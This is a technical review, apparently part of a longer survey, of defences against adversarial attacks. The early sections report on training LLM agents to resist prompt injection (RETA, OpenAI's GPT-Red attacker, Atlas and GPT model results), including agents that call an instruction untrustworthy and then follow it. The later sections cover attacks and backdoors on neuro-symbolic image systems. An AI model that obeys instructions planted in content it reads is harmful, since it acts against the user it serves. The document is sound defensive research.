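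RETA also trains the agent to write down, before each action, whether anything it has just read tries to redirect it and whether its next action follows from the user's request. The request is a more stable reference than any list of suspicious phrases because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction endlessly but can't change what the user asked for. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for rejecting the hidden instruction, for completing the user's task and, with a lower weight, for sound reasoning. An agent that blocks the attack by abandoning the task loses the reward for completing it.

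The table compares versions of the training on Qwen3-4B. Attack success is for the adaptive attack that RETA found hardest to resist:

| Training | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Imitation of safe examples, including those from the collapsed attacker | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates only | 50.0% | 44.3% |
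| Training on the varied attacks, without RETA's reasoning and combined rewards | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| RETA | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Both varied attacks and written reasoning seem to help. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time with RETA, compared with 32.1% for the untrained model and 12.5% for MetaSecAlign, an earlier training method. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rates were 3.8%, 14.2% and 5.0%, respectively.

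These tests are small, with only 40 cases for each adaptive attack. The averages for Qwen3-4B correspond to 7 successful attacks in 240 attempts against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign. On Llama, the counts were closer, at 9 and 12. MetaSecAlign also completed more of the users' tasks under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, at 69.2% versus 55.8% for RETA.

The agent still sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then followed it anyway, because the training rewarded the final outcome and the reasoning separately, without checking that each action matched the reasoning. In other failures, the agent rejected information from an email or web page that it needed for the user's task. Writing out its reasoning also makes the agent slower. He and colleagues didn't test attacks that build up over several sessions.

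### OpenAI's browser agent and GPT-Red

OpenAI has used a learned attacker on a much larger scale. When it launched the agent in its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that OpenAI had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker the company had trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker could test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent and see the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks that still worked and released it to all Atlas users. The company also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully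 solved.

The successor to this attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps for internal use. It learns alongside a group of defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In each round, the attacker may write in one place, such as a search result. It earns a reward if the attack works and breaks no rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that didn't learn.

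Wallace and colleagues saw the same collapse as He and colleagues. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They addressed this by using many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single approach worked on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, it trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation, along with whole datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in its best group. On one class of direct attacks, which arrive in the user's message, it resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct attacks,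 and that tests found no loss of general ability. The company also tested for needless refusals, since a model can appear safer simply because it refuses more requests.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection of human-written attacks from a 2025 competition. Those attacks predate the model, however, and Google's experience with Gemini shows how much a fixed test can overstate a new model's robustness. GPT-Red's attacks adapt to each model, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also pointed out that attacks through tools and outside content still succeeded more often than direct ones.

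OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. However, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that indirect attacks succeeded in 8.5% of tested scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

The two figures for Astra may differ partly because OpenAI's is an average over single attempts. A real attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, 40 attempts on the same scenario have about an 8% chance of at least one success.

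## How an attack on the network affects symbolic reasoning

A symbolic program doesn't take an image's pixels as input, so an attacker who alters the image can't affect the program directly. But the program uses the symbols the network outputs, even when they are wrong. If the network classifies a 3 as an 8, an addition program does the arithmetic correctly but with the wrong digit. The program can limit the damage, pass it on or spread it to other parts of the answer, depending on the rule and how the system uses it. The experiments described here attacked networks that had only ordinary training, so they show the program's effect without adversarial training.

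### How a rule can spread an error

*Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives a small example in which a system reads two handwritten digits, each between 1 and 4, and is constrained to answers that sum to 5. The only valid answers are therefore (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

The images show a 1 and a 4. For the first image, the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 to the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second image is hard to read, so the network assigns 0.251 to 4 and just under 0.25 to each of the other three digits.

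Without the rule, the system multiplies the two digits' probabilities and picks the most probable pair. This is (1, 4), with a probability of 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.226. With the rule, it sets the probability of every invalid pair to zero and divides the others by their total $Z$:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid x_1+x_2=5)=\frac{p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)}{Z}$$

Only (1, 4), at 0.226, and (2, 3), at 0.025, still have a probability above zero. Dividing by their total, 0.251, raises the probability of (1, 4) to 0.90. The rule has made the system much more confident in the right answer.

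Suppose an attacker then alters only the first image, so that the network's output for it changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0).

| | Answer without the rule | Answer with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | (1, 4), probability 0.226, no errors | (1, 4), probability 0.90, no errors |
| First image attacked | (2, 4), probability 0.226, one error | (2, 3), probability 0.90, two errors |

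With the rule, the system now misreads the second digit too, although the attack did not alter that image and the rule is true. The rule requires the digits to sum to 5. Changing the second digit from 4 to 3 hardly lowers the probability, while changing the first from 2 back to 1 divides it by nine, so the system answers (2, 3). The rule also hides the attack, because (2, 3) satisfies it, whereas (2, 4) would visibly break it.

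The result depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the second digit. If it gives 4 a probability of 0.97 and each other digit 0.01, then after the attack (1, 4) scores 0.097 and (2, 3) only 0.009. The system answers (1, 4) with a probability of 0.92, so the rule has corrected the error caused by the attack. The rule does this whenever the network gives 4 more than nine times the probability of 3. Below that ratio, the rule spreads the error to the second digit.

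Teso concludes that hardening one network is not enough when several networks feed the same program, because an attacker can use the weakest one to change symbols that the others supply. Knowing the rule may also help the attacker. In the example, the easiest way to change the second digit is to alter the first image.

### A limit on how much the answer can change

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, came to a more reassuring conclusion about a different kind of system. In a neural probabilistic circuit, a network reads attributes such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, which is a model of how attributes and classes occur together, then gives the probability of each class for each combination of attributes. The system weights these by the probability of each combination and adds them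 up:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_K}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)\;P(y\mid a_1,\dots,a_K)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the class and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ the attributes. The product assumes that the attributes are independent given the image.

They measure the effect of an attack by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In Teso's example, the network's output for the first digit moves from (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), a distance of 0.8. For a clean image $x$ and an attacked image $\tilde x$, Chen and Zhao prove that

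$$d\big(P(Y\mid x),P(Y\mid\tilde x)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}d\big(P(A_k\mid x),P(A_k\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

If an attack shifts the colour probabilities by 0.3 and the shape probabilities by 0.2, the class probabilities can shift by at most 0.5.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the class probabilities shift no more than the probabilities of the attribute combinations do. For each combination, the class probabilities add up to 1, so when an attack moves some probability from one combination to another, the circuit moves at most that much from some classes to others, and some of the changes may cancel out. The second step uses independence to show that the combinations shift no more than the separate attributes do in total.

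Chen and Zhao's theorem shows that the circuit cannot enlarge the total change, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that adding the circuit does not affect robustness. A small change can still reverse a close decision. If two classes have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, moving 0.03 from the first to the second is enough. The limit also becomes useless when there are many attributes, since five shifts of 0.2 add up to 1, which allows any change.

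In experiments, a circuit classified pictures of five handwritten digits by their sum. It got 99.4% of clean pictures right. Under a PGD attack on one digit at a time, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.11, the network misread the attacked digit almost every time and the system's accuracy fell below 40%. Two other classifiers that reason from attributes did worse. The pictures contained only ten different combinations of digits, and any two combinations differed in all five places, so the four unattacked digits were enough to identify the sum. The ordinary circuit made poor use of them, and a modified version, RNPC, was designed to use them better.

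Errors can also spread between attributes before they reach the circuit. On traffic signs, attacking any one attribute made the network worse at recognising the others. Chen and Zhao suggest this happens because attributes often occur together. Every diamond-shaped sign in the data was white, for instance, so the network may have learned to judge colour partly by shape. The theorem allows for this because it adds up the changes in all the attributes, including those the attacker did not target.

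### Averaging and conditioning

The two results are compatible because the systems do different calculations with the network's probabilities. The circuit takes an average over all combinations of attributes, and averaging cannot enlarge a change. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) proves more generally that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the total variation distance between them, even if the function uses independent randomness.

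Teso's system instead conditions on a rule. It discards every pair of digits that breaks the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can enlarge a change. According to *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), conditioning multiplies the distance by at most 2 divided by the probability that the condition holds. In Teso's example, the two digits sum to 5 with a probability of about 0.25 before the system applies the rule, so the distance could grow at most eightfold.

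In that example, the probabilities of the pairs shift by 0.8, the same amount as the network's output for the first digit, so the shift does not grow. The number of wrong digits increases because the rule ties the second digit to the first. The second digit's probabilities therefore also shift by 0.8, whereas they would not change without the rule.

A change does grow when the network's outputs nearly contradict the rule. Suppose the images again show a 1 and a 4, but the network now outputs (0.01, 0.001, 0.989, 0) for the first and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for the second. The most probable first digit is 3, which would require the second to be 2, but the network gives that a probability of 0. The only pairs left are (1, 4), with a probability of 0.005, and (2, 3), with 0.0005. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the system correctly answers (1, 4) with a probability of 0.91.

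An attacker who swaps 0.01 and 0.001 shifts the network's output by only 0.009. The system then answers (2, 3) with a probability of 0.91, a shift of 0.82, which is about 91 times the shift in the network's output. The rule had recovered the right answer from very small probabilities, and a small change is enough to reverse their order.

The same program can average or condition. It averages when it predicts the sum of two unknown digits, adding up the probabilities of the pairs that give each sum. Every pair has exactly one sum, so nothing is discarded. When someone gives the program the sum and asks for the digits, it conditions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula that covers both cases, since it divides by a total that equals 1 for ordinary addition. A developer can therefore check this total to see whether the program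 could enlarge an attack. A total far below 1 means that the network's outputs conflict with the rules.

### Attacks on Scallop programs

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of system on six tasks. In the first, a network passes symbols to a program written in Scallop, a logic programming language. In the second, a network of similar design learns the whole task, including any arithmetic. To save computation, Scallop considers only the $k$ most probable ways to reach each answer. For example, two ways to reach a sum of 5 are to read the digits as 1 and 4 or as 2 and 3.

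The attacker had white-box access to the whole system, including the program. For the digit tasks and CIFAR-10, the attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and took 100 steps. At that limit, the attack broke the leaf classifiers completely, so Richards and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.007 for leaves and used 200 steps. For speech, they used a limit of 0.001 and 200 steps. For Pathfinder, a path-following task on pictures, they kept the limit of 0.03 but took only 10 steps because the program was slow.

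The table gives their results with $k=3$. Attack success is the share of clean accuracy that the attack destroys, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

| Task | Clean accuracy, network alone | Clean accuracy, with program | Attack success, network alone | Attack success, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
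| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 2 digits | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 3 digits | 98.8% | 98.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

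The program helped when it supplied arithmetic or counting, and it helped more as the number of images grew. Counting gives the fairest comparison because both systems were almost equally accurate on clean images, whereas the network alone had never properly learned to add five digits. Very small and very large sums are rare in that task, so the network saw few examples of them.

The program seems to have helped because it added no weakness of its own. If an attack makes the network misread each digit with probability $q$, and any misreading spoils the sum, the attack succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^n$ on $n$ digits. For the systems with an addition program, the success rates of 4.5%, 6.6% and 10.4% all correspond to a $q$ of 2.2% or 2.3%, so the attack was no more effective per digit when there were more digits to add. For the network alone, the equivalent figure in the counting task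 rose from 2.7% per digit with two images to 7.3% with five, which suggests that the attack also exploited the learned counting.

The gap was larger when training data was scarce. With 5% of the training data, the network alone added three digits correctly 17.8% of the time, and attacks removed 72.4% of that accuracy. With the program, clean accuracy was 91.7% and attack success was 11.5%. For counting among three digits, more data reduced attack success against the network alone from 26.7% to 10.0%, as the network learned to count more reliably.

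Gradient masking might account for part of the advantage, because Scallop keeps only the $k$ most probable ways to reach an answer and gives the attacker no gradient for the rest. But raising $k$ from 3 to 5 changed attack success on the digit tasks by less than two percentage points. A bigger concern is that the attack was weak, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, a tenth of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for handwritten digits. If a stronger attack could make the network misread almost any digit, a program that adds correctly would not help.

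On the other four tasks, the program barely helped or made things worse. For CIFAR-10, the network predicted 11 properties, such as "has wheels" and "has antlers", and the program looked up the matching class. Several classes in this list differ by a single property. A cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, and a deer differs from a horse only in having antlers. An attacker can therefore turn one valid class into another by changing one symbol. Arithmetic has the same weakness, since one wrong digit changes the sum, but the arithmetic program also replaces a calculation that the network would otherwise have to learn, while the class lookup replaces very little.

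### Reasoning shortcuts

The Pathfinder program, by contrast, failed because the network had learned a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues define this as giving accurate answers that obey the rules while attaching the wrong meanings to symbols. The driving network that reports pedestrians as red lights is an example.

Shortcuts arise because the training data usually gives the correct final answers but not the correct symbols. Suppose a system learns addition from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, so it has the same training loss as a network that reads the digits correctly. It fails only on new combinations, such as 2 + 4, for which it answers 7.

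More examples rule out many wrong readings of the digits, but for some programs no amount of data rules out all of them. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) gives the example of a program that reports whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every symbol wrong but always gives the right answer. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which symbols can be exchanged without breaking any rule.

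A network can also satisfy a rule trivially. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A network trained mainly on the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could satisfy it by never reporting a pedestrian.

In the Pathfinder experiment, the network was supposed to output roughly 3,000 facts about which pixels contain a dot and which neighbouring pixels are connected. Richards and colleagues plotted these facts and found that they did not match the picture. The network produced nearly the same pattern every time and switched a single dot on or off to indicate its answer, so it was doing the classification itself and the program only passed on the result.

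The shortcut did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 73.4% with the program and 72.6% without it. But attacks removed 99.0% of that accuracy with the program and 71.3% without it. Richards and colleagues therefore link shortcuts to greater vulnerability. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and the study had no version of the program without a shortcut for comparison. Reliance on a single dot does not explain the difference either, since the network alone also makes a single yes-or-no decision. The programs for leaves and spoken words also made attacks more successful, though the study did not report shortcuts for them.

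Shortcuts also make it harder to tell what a robustness test has measured. If an attacker makes a network read 3 + 5 as 4 + 4, the sum is still 8, so the system passes a test that checks only the final answer. The misreading matters when someone reads the symbols as an explanation or uses the network with another program. Bembenek and Murray similarly point out that it is easy to prove that an addition program never returns less than either of its inputs, but the proof concerns the digits the network reports, which may not be the digits in the images.

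The most direct remedy is to label some of the training data with the correct symbols. Marconato and colleagues note that these labels are often expensive and that avoiding shortcuts without them remains an open problem.

### Backdoors and reachable answers

A rule can protect a system by making certain answers impossible. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) measured this protection on four reasoning tasks. It studied backdoor attacks, which rely on poisoned training data, rather than adversarial examples. The attacker added a trigger, such as a small patch, to 10% of the training images and changed their labels to the answer the trigger should later produce.

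DeepProbLog was compared with ordinary networks that had the same image-reading layers. In the arithmetic tasks, the system reads one digit from an image, receives a second number directly, and adds or multiplies the two. The attacker can change only the image, so the second number limits which answers the attack can produce. To make a multiplication program return 0, the trigger only has to make the network classify the image as 0, because any number times zero is zero. Other answers depend on the second number. For example, making the network classify the image as 3 produces 24 only when the second number is 8. An answer of 13 is impossible because no two digits multiply to 13.

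Corallo and colleagues call this limit the reachability of the target answer $y_t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(y_t)=\max_{z}\;\Pr_{c}\big[\mathcal{K}(z,c)=y_t\big]$$

Here $z$ is the symbol that the trigger produces, $c$ is the part of the input that the attacker can't change, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the program. Reachability is the share of inputs for which the best single choice of symbol leads to the target. If the trigger always produces the same symbol, the attack's success rate cannot exceed the reachability.

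In two further tasks, a program restricts which clothes can go together, and another derives driving actions from a street scene. In the driving task, the attacker controls the whole image, so reachability is 100% for any possible set of actions and 0% for an impossible one. The table gives the success rates for a visible patch:

| Task | Target answer | Reachability | Attack success, network alone | Attack success, DeepProbLog |
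|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 10.5% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing | Bag | 81.2% | 99.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 56.6% | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Driving | Drive forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving | Drive forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

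With this trigger, attack success stayed close to reachability. With less visible triggers, it was often well below reachability, which is therefore better understood as an upper limit on attack success than as a prediction. For example, a trigger that slightly warps the image made the driving system choose "drive forward" only 58.5% of the time.

The network learned the trigger despite the program. When Corallo and colleagues examined the network's internal values, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster even when the attack failed. The poisoned network still produced false symbols, and the program only kept them from leading to the target answer. Someone who reused that network with a different program could reactivate the backdoor.

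The rules gave much less protection against an attacker who wanted any wrong answer. In this version, the poisoned labels were one higher than the correct ones. On addition, the patch succeeded 92.6% of the time against DeepProbLog and 98.4% of the time against the network alone. On driving, the rates were 95.7% and 94.6%. The network can raise a sum by one by reporting a digit that is one too high, whatever the second number is. Multiplication was harder to attack. The patch succeeded 51.6% of the time, and the rate varied widely between runs. The network can raise a product by one only when the second number is 1. If the second number is 5, for instance, the program can return 15 or 20 but not 16.

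The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples, although the study didn't test them. An attacker who alters an image after training can still produce only the answers that the program allows. But that attacker may also know the second number and can choose a different false digit for each input. To get 24, the attacker can make the network report a 3 when the second number is 8, and a 6 when it is 4. The program still blocks 13, as well as 24 when the second number is 5, but the attacker can still cause some other wrong answer.

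## Adversarial training of networks that feed a symbolic program

Very few researchers have adversarially trained a network that feeds a symbolic program. Richards and colleagues, who attacked Scallop programs but did not adversarially train them, noted in 2025 that little work examines such combined systems. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, found no earlier survey of how to test or verify them. Chen and Zhao ran the most direct experiment, a small one on traffic signs, in 2025. Other evidence comes from related designs, in which the second stage is a small network or the rules only correct a classifier.

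### Attacking the answer or the symbols

Let $M_\theta$ be the network, which turns an image into probabilities for each symbol, and $P$ the program, which turns those into probabilities for each answer. The program is fixed, so training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The min-max objective then applies to the whole system:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(P(M_\theta(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

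The inner attack follows the gradient from the loss on the answer back through the program and the network to the pixels. It needs only the correct answer $y$, which ordinary training data includes.

A developer can instead attack the symbols and leave the program out. If $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are the correct symbols and $M_\theta^{(k)}$ gives the probabilities for symbol $k$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(M_\theta^{(k)}(x+\delta),\,s_k\big)\Big]$$

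This version needs a correct label for every symbol.

The two attacks can choose different changes to the same images. Suppose a system adds a 3 and a 4, and the attacker can make the network read them as either (4, 4) or (4, 3). In both cases, the network gives each digit it reports a probability of 0.9 and the alternative, 3 or 4, a probability of 0.1.

| Reading after the attack | Probability of the correct sum, 7 | Loss on the answer | Loss on the symbols |
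|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0.18 | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| (4, 3) | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4.61 |

An attack on the answer produces (4, 4) rather than (4, 3), because swapping the digits leaves the sum correct. An attack on the symbols produces (4, 3), because that makes both digits wrong. Training against the answer attack therefore does almost nothing to correct the swap.

If the system only ever adds, swapping the two digits is harmless, and training the network to resist the swap may waste some of its capacity. The swap matters if someone reuses the network for subtraction, where 3 − 4 becomes 4 − 3. Training on answers alone also can't correct a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut gives the right answers. A developer without symbol labels could penalise differences between the symbol probabilities on clean and attacked images, much as TRADES does with class probabilities. But that would stabilise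 whatever meanings the network had learned, including wrong ones.

### When the program blocks the gradient

PGD can attack the answer only if the program passes on a useful gradient. If the program picks the most probable digit for each image and adds the results, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding pixel values, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. Adversarial training is then little more than training on random noise, and the network will appear highly robust when tested with the same attack.

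*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) raises this concern about ROCK, a classifier that labels the parts of an object and then predicts the object's class from them. ROCK's published robustness may be overstated because one of its steps has no gradient.

Scallop keeps at most $k$ proofs, or ways to reach each answer, which hides only part of the gradient from an attack. Two digits can add up to 7 in eight ways, so with $k=3$ the attack gets no gradient for five of them. Five digits can add up to 22 in 6,000 ways. Richards and colleagues lowered $k$ after training to check whether the dropped proofs mattered. Attack success hardly changed on digits, CIFAR-10 or leaves, and rose by about 1% in one of two speech models. Unlikely proofs therefore seem to have helped the attacker little. But the check doesn't rule out gradient masking, because every version of the program still dropped some proofs.

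An adaptive test has to get around the missing gradient. For a hard choice, the tester can run the real program forwards but take the gradient from a soft version, which adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs for each sum. For dropped proofs, the tester can attack a copy of the system with a much larger $k$. A tester who knows the rules can also bypass the program and push the network towards particular wrong symbols. To change the sum from 7 to 8, the attack could aim for (4, 4) or (3, 5). An altered image from any of these attacks counts as a success only if it makes the original system give a wrong answer.

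### Classifiers that first find the parts

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a classifier whose intermediate output people can read. Its first network, the segmenter, assigns every pixel to the background or to a part of an object, such as a head or a leg. A tiny second network predicts the class from this segmentation alone. One version first reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. The second network learns its weights, so it is not strictly a symbolic program, but the parts have the same role as symbols.

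The inner attack aims only at the class, while the loss corrects both the class and the parts:

$$(1-c)\,L_{\text{class}}(x+\delta^*,y)+c\,L_{\text{parts}}(x+\delta^*,s),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{class}}(x+\delta,y)$$

Here $s$ is the correct map of the parts and $c$ sets the balance. Training used ten PGD steps at a limit of 8/255. The table compares the five-number version with an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

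| Training | Dataset | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, robust | Part-based, clean | Part-based, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Part-ImageNet | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| PGD | Cityscapes | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| PGD | PASCAL-Part | 47.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| TRADES | Part-ImageNet | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| TRADES | Cityscapes | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
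| TRADES | PASCAL-Part | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

The part-based models balanced clean accuracy and robustness better than the ResNet under both PGD training and TRADES. For PGD training, Sitawarin and colleagues chose part-based models about as robust as the ResNet, so the improvement appears as higher clean accuracy. For TRADES, they aimed for similar clean accuracy, so the improvement appears mainly as greater robustness.

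Most of the gain in clean accuracy came from the part labels. Without them, the same design trained with PGD on Part-ImageNet had 78.1% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy. Adding the labels raised clean accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.7 points. The model selection method partly explains why robust accuracy did not rise. *Feature Averaging* (2024) supports the value of more detailed labels with theory and with experiments in which they improved robust classification.

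Outlining every part by hand is slow, but labels that take less work did almost as well in some cases. Using rough boxes around the parts instead lowered clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet by 1.5 points and did not reduce robustness, though boxes did much worse on PASCAL-Part. Sitawarin and colleagues could also drop 90% of the hand-made outlines if another segmentation model supplied the missing ones.

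They also designed attacks on the intermediate stage. One targeted the class and the parts together, and was always weaker than plain PGD. Another approach was to find an image with a badly wrong part map, then attack the class from there. A few versions of this beat PGD, but none beat AutoAttack. In the examples they examined, successful attacks changed the part labels of most of the object's pixels to wrong ones but left the shapes of the parts intact, which may explain some of the robustness.

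### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people understand, such as "red" or "round", and computes the class from them, usually with a linear model. Chen and Zhao describe two earlier studies of attacks on these models. Rasheed and colleagues attacked the final class prediction and found these models more robust than ordinary networks. Sinha and colleagues attacked the concept predictions, found that this often led to wrong classes, and developed a form of adversarial training to keep the concept predictions stable.

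In their own experiment, Chen and Zhao also trained the network against attacks on the symbols. On traffic signs, an attack on one attribute had also damaged the others. To reduce this, they attacked one randomly chosen attribute at each training step, then trained the network on both clean and attacked images. If the attack makes a white diamond look less white while its shape label stays "diamond", the network learns to recognise the shape without relying on the colour.

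After this training, an attack on one attribute did much less harm to the others, and the whole system became more robust. It also did better than rival concept models across the attack strengths tested. But Chen and Zhao describe adversarial training only for their own systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the symbolic part. The experiment covered one simplified dataset with four classes.

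### KEMLP: rules that correct a classifier

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses rules to override a classifier. Its system, KEMLP, has a main network that recognises road signs and several weaker detectors for features such as shape and content. Rules connect the detectors to the main network. A rule can make a feature sufficient to identify a sign, or it can require a sign to have a feature, as in "a stop sign is an octagon".

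For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows a stop sign, KEMLP gives each answer $o$ a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(b_o+w_*[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here $s_*$ is the main network's answer, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the detectors' outputs. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ and offsets $b_o$ come from training data.

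Suppose an attacker makes the main network output "stop sign", but the shape detector finds no octagon. If the main network has weight 1, the octagon rule has weight 2 and the offsets are zero, "stop sign" scores $e^1$ because it matches the network's output but breaks the rule. "Not a stop sign" scores $e^2$. The probability of a stop sign is therefore 0.27, and KEMLP rejects the network's answer.

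Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German road sign, with both ordinary and adversarially trained main networks. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Limit used to train the main network | Clean, network alone | Clean, with KEMLP | Attacked, network alone | Attacked, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 99.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 4/255 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 68.9% | 79.6% |
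| 8/255 | 93.7% | 96.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| 16/255 | 84.5% | 94.7% | 71.9% | 85.6% |
| 32/255 | 74.7% | 91.5% | 65.6% | 83.2% |

KEMLP with an ordinary network matched the network adversarially trained at 8/255 while losing less clean accuracy. Combining KEMLP with adversarial training worked better than either alone. The rules also recovered much of the clean accuracy lost to strong adversarial training.

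The comparison favours KEMLP because the white-box attacker had access only to its main network, whereas the adversarially trained networks faced an attack designed for them. Gürel and colleagues also ran black-box attacks on a copy of the whole pipeline, but a fully informed attacker would use the gradients of all the detectors to look for one change that fools several at once.

Their theory leaves out this attacker too. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are $n$ detectors for each kind of rule. If each detector gives a correct signal with probability $\alpha$ and a false one with probability $\epsilon$, KEMLP's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked inputs, is at least

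$$1-e^{-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.3$ and $n=8$, this gives 98%. But the proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors, and an attacker who targets them jointly can make them fail at the same time.

KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy on stop signs attacked with stickers from 5% to 87.5%. The best network trained against ℓ∞ attacks reached 50% without KEMLP. A network trained against small patches, which resemble stickers more closely, reached 90% alone and 100% with KEMLP. All these accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images.

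The rules also helped with image changes that adversarial training made the network worse at handling. When Gürel and colleagues altered the contrast of the images, the ordinary network classified 57.6% correctly and the network adversarially trained at 8/255 only 32.0%. Adding KEMLP raised these figures to 72.4% and 66.7%.

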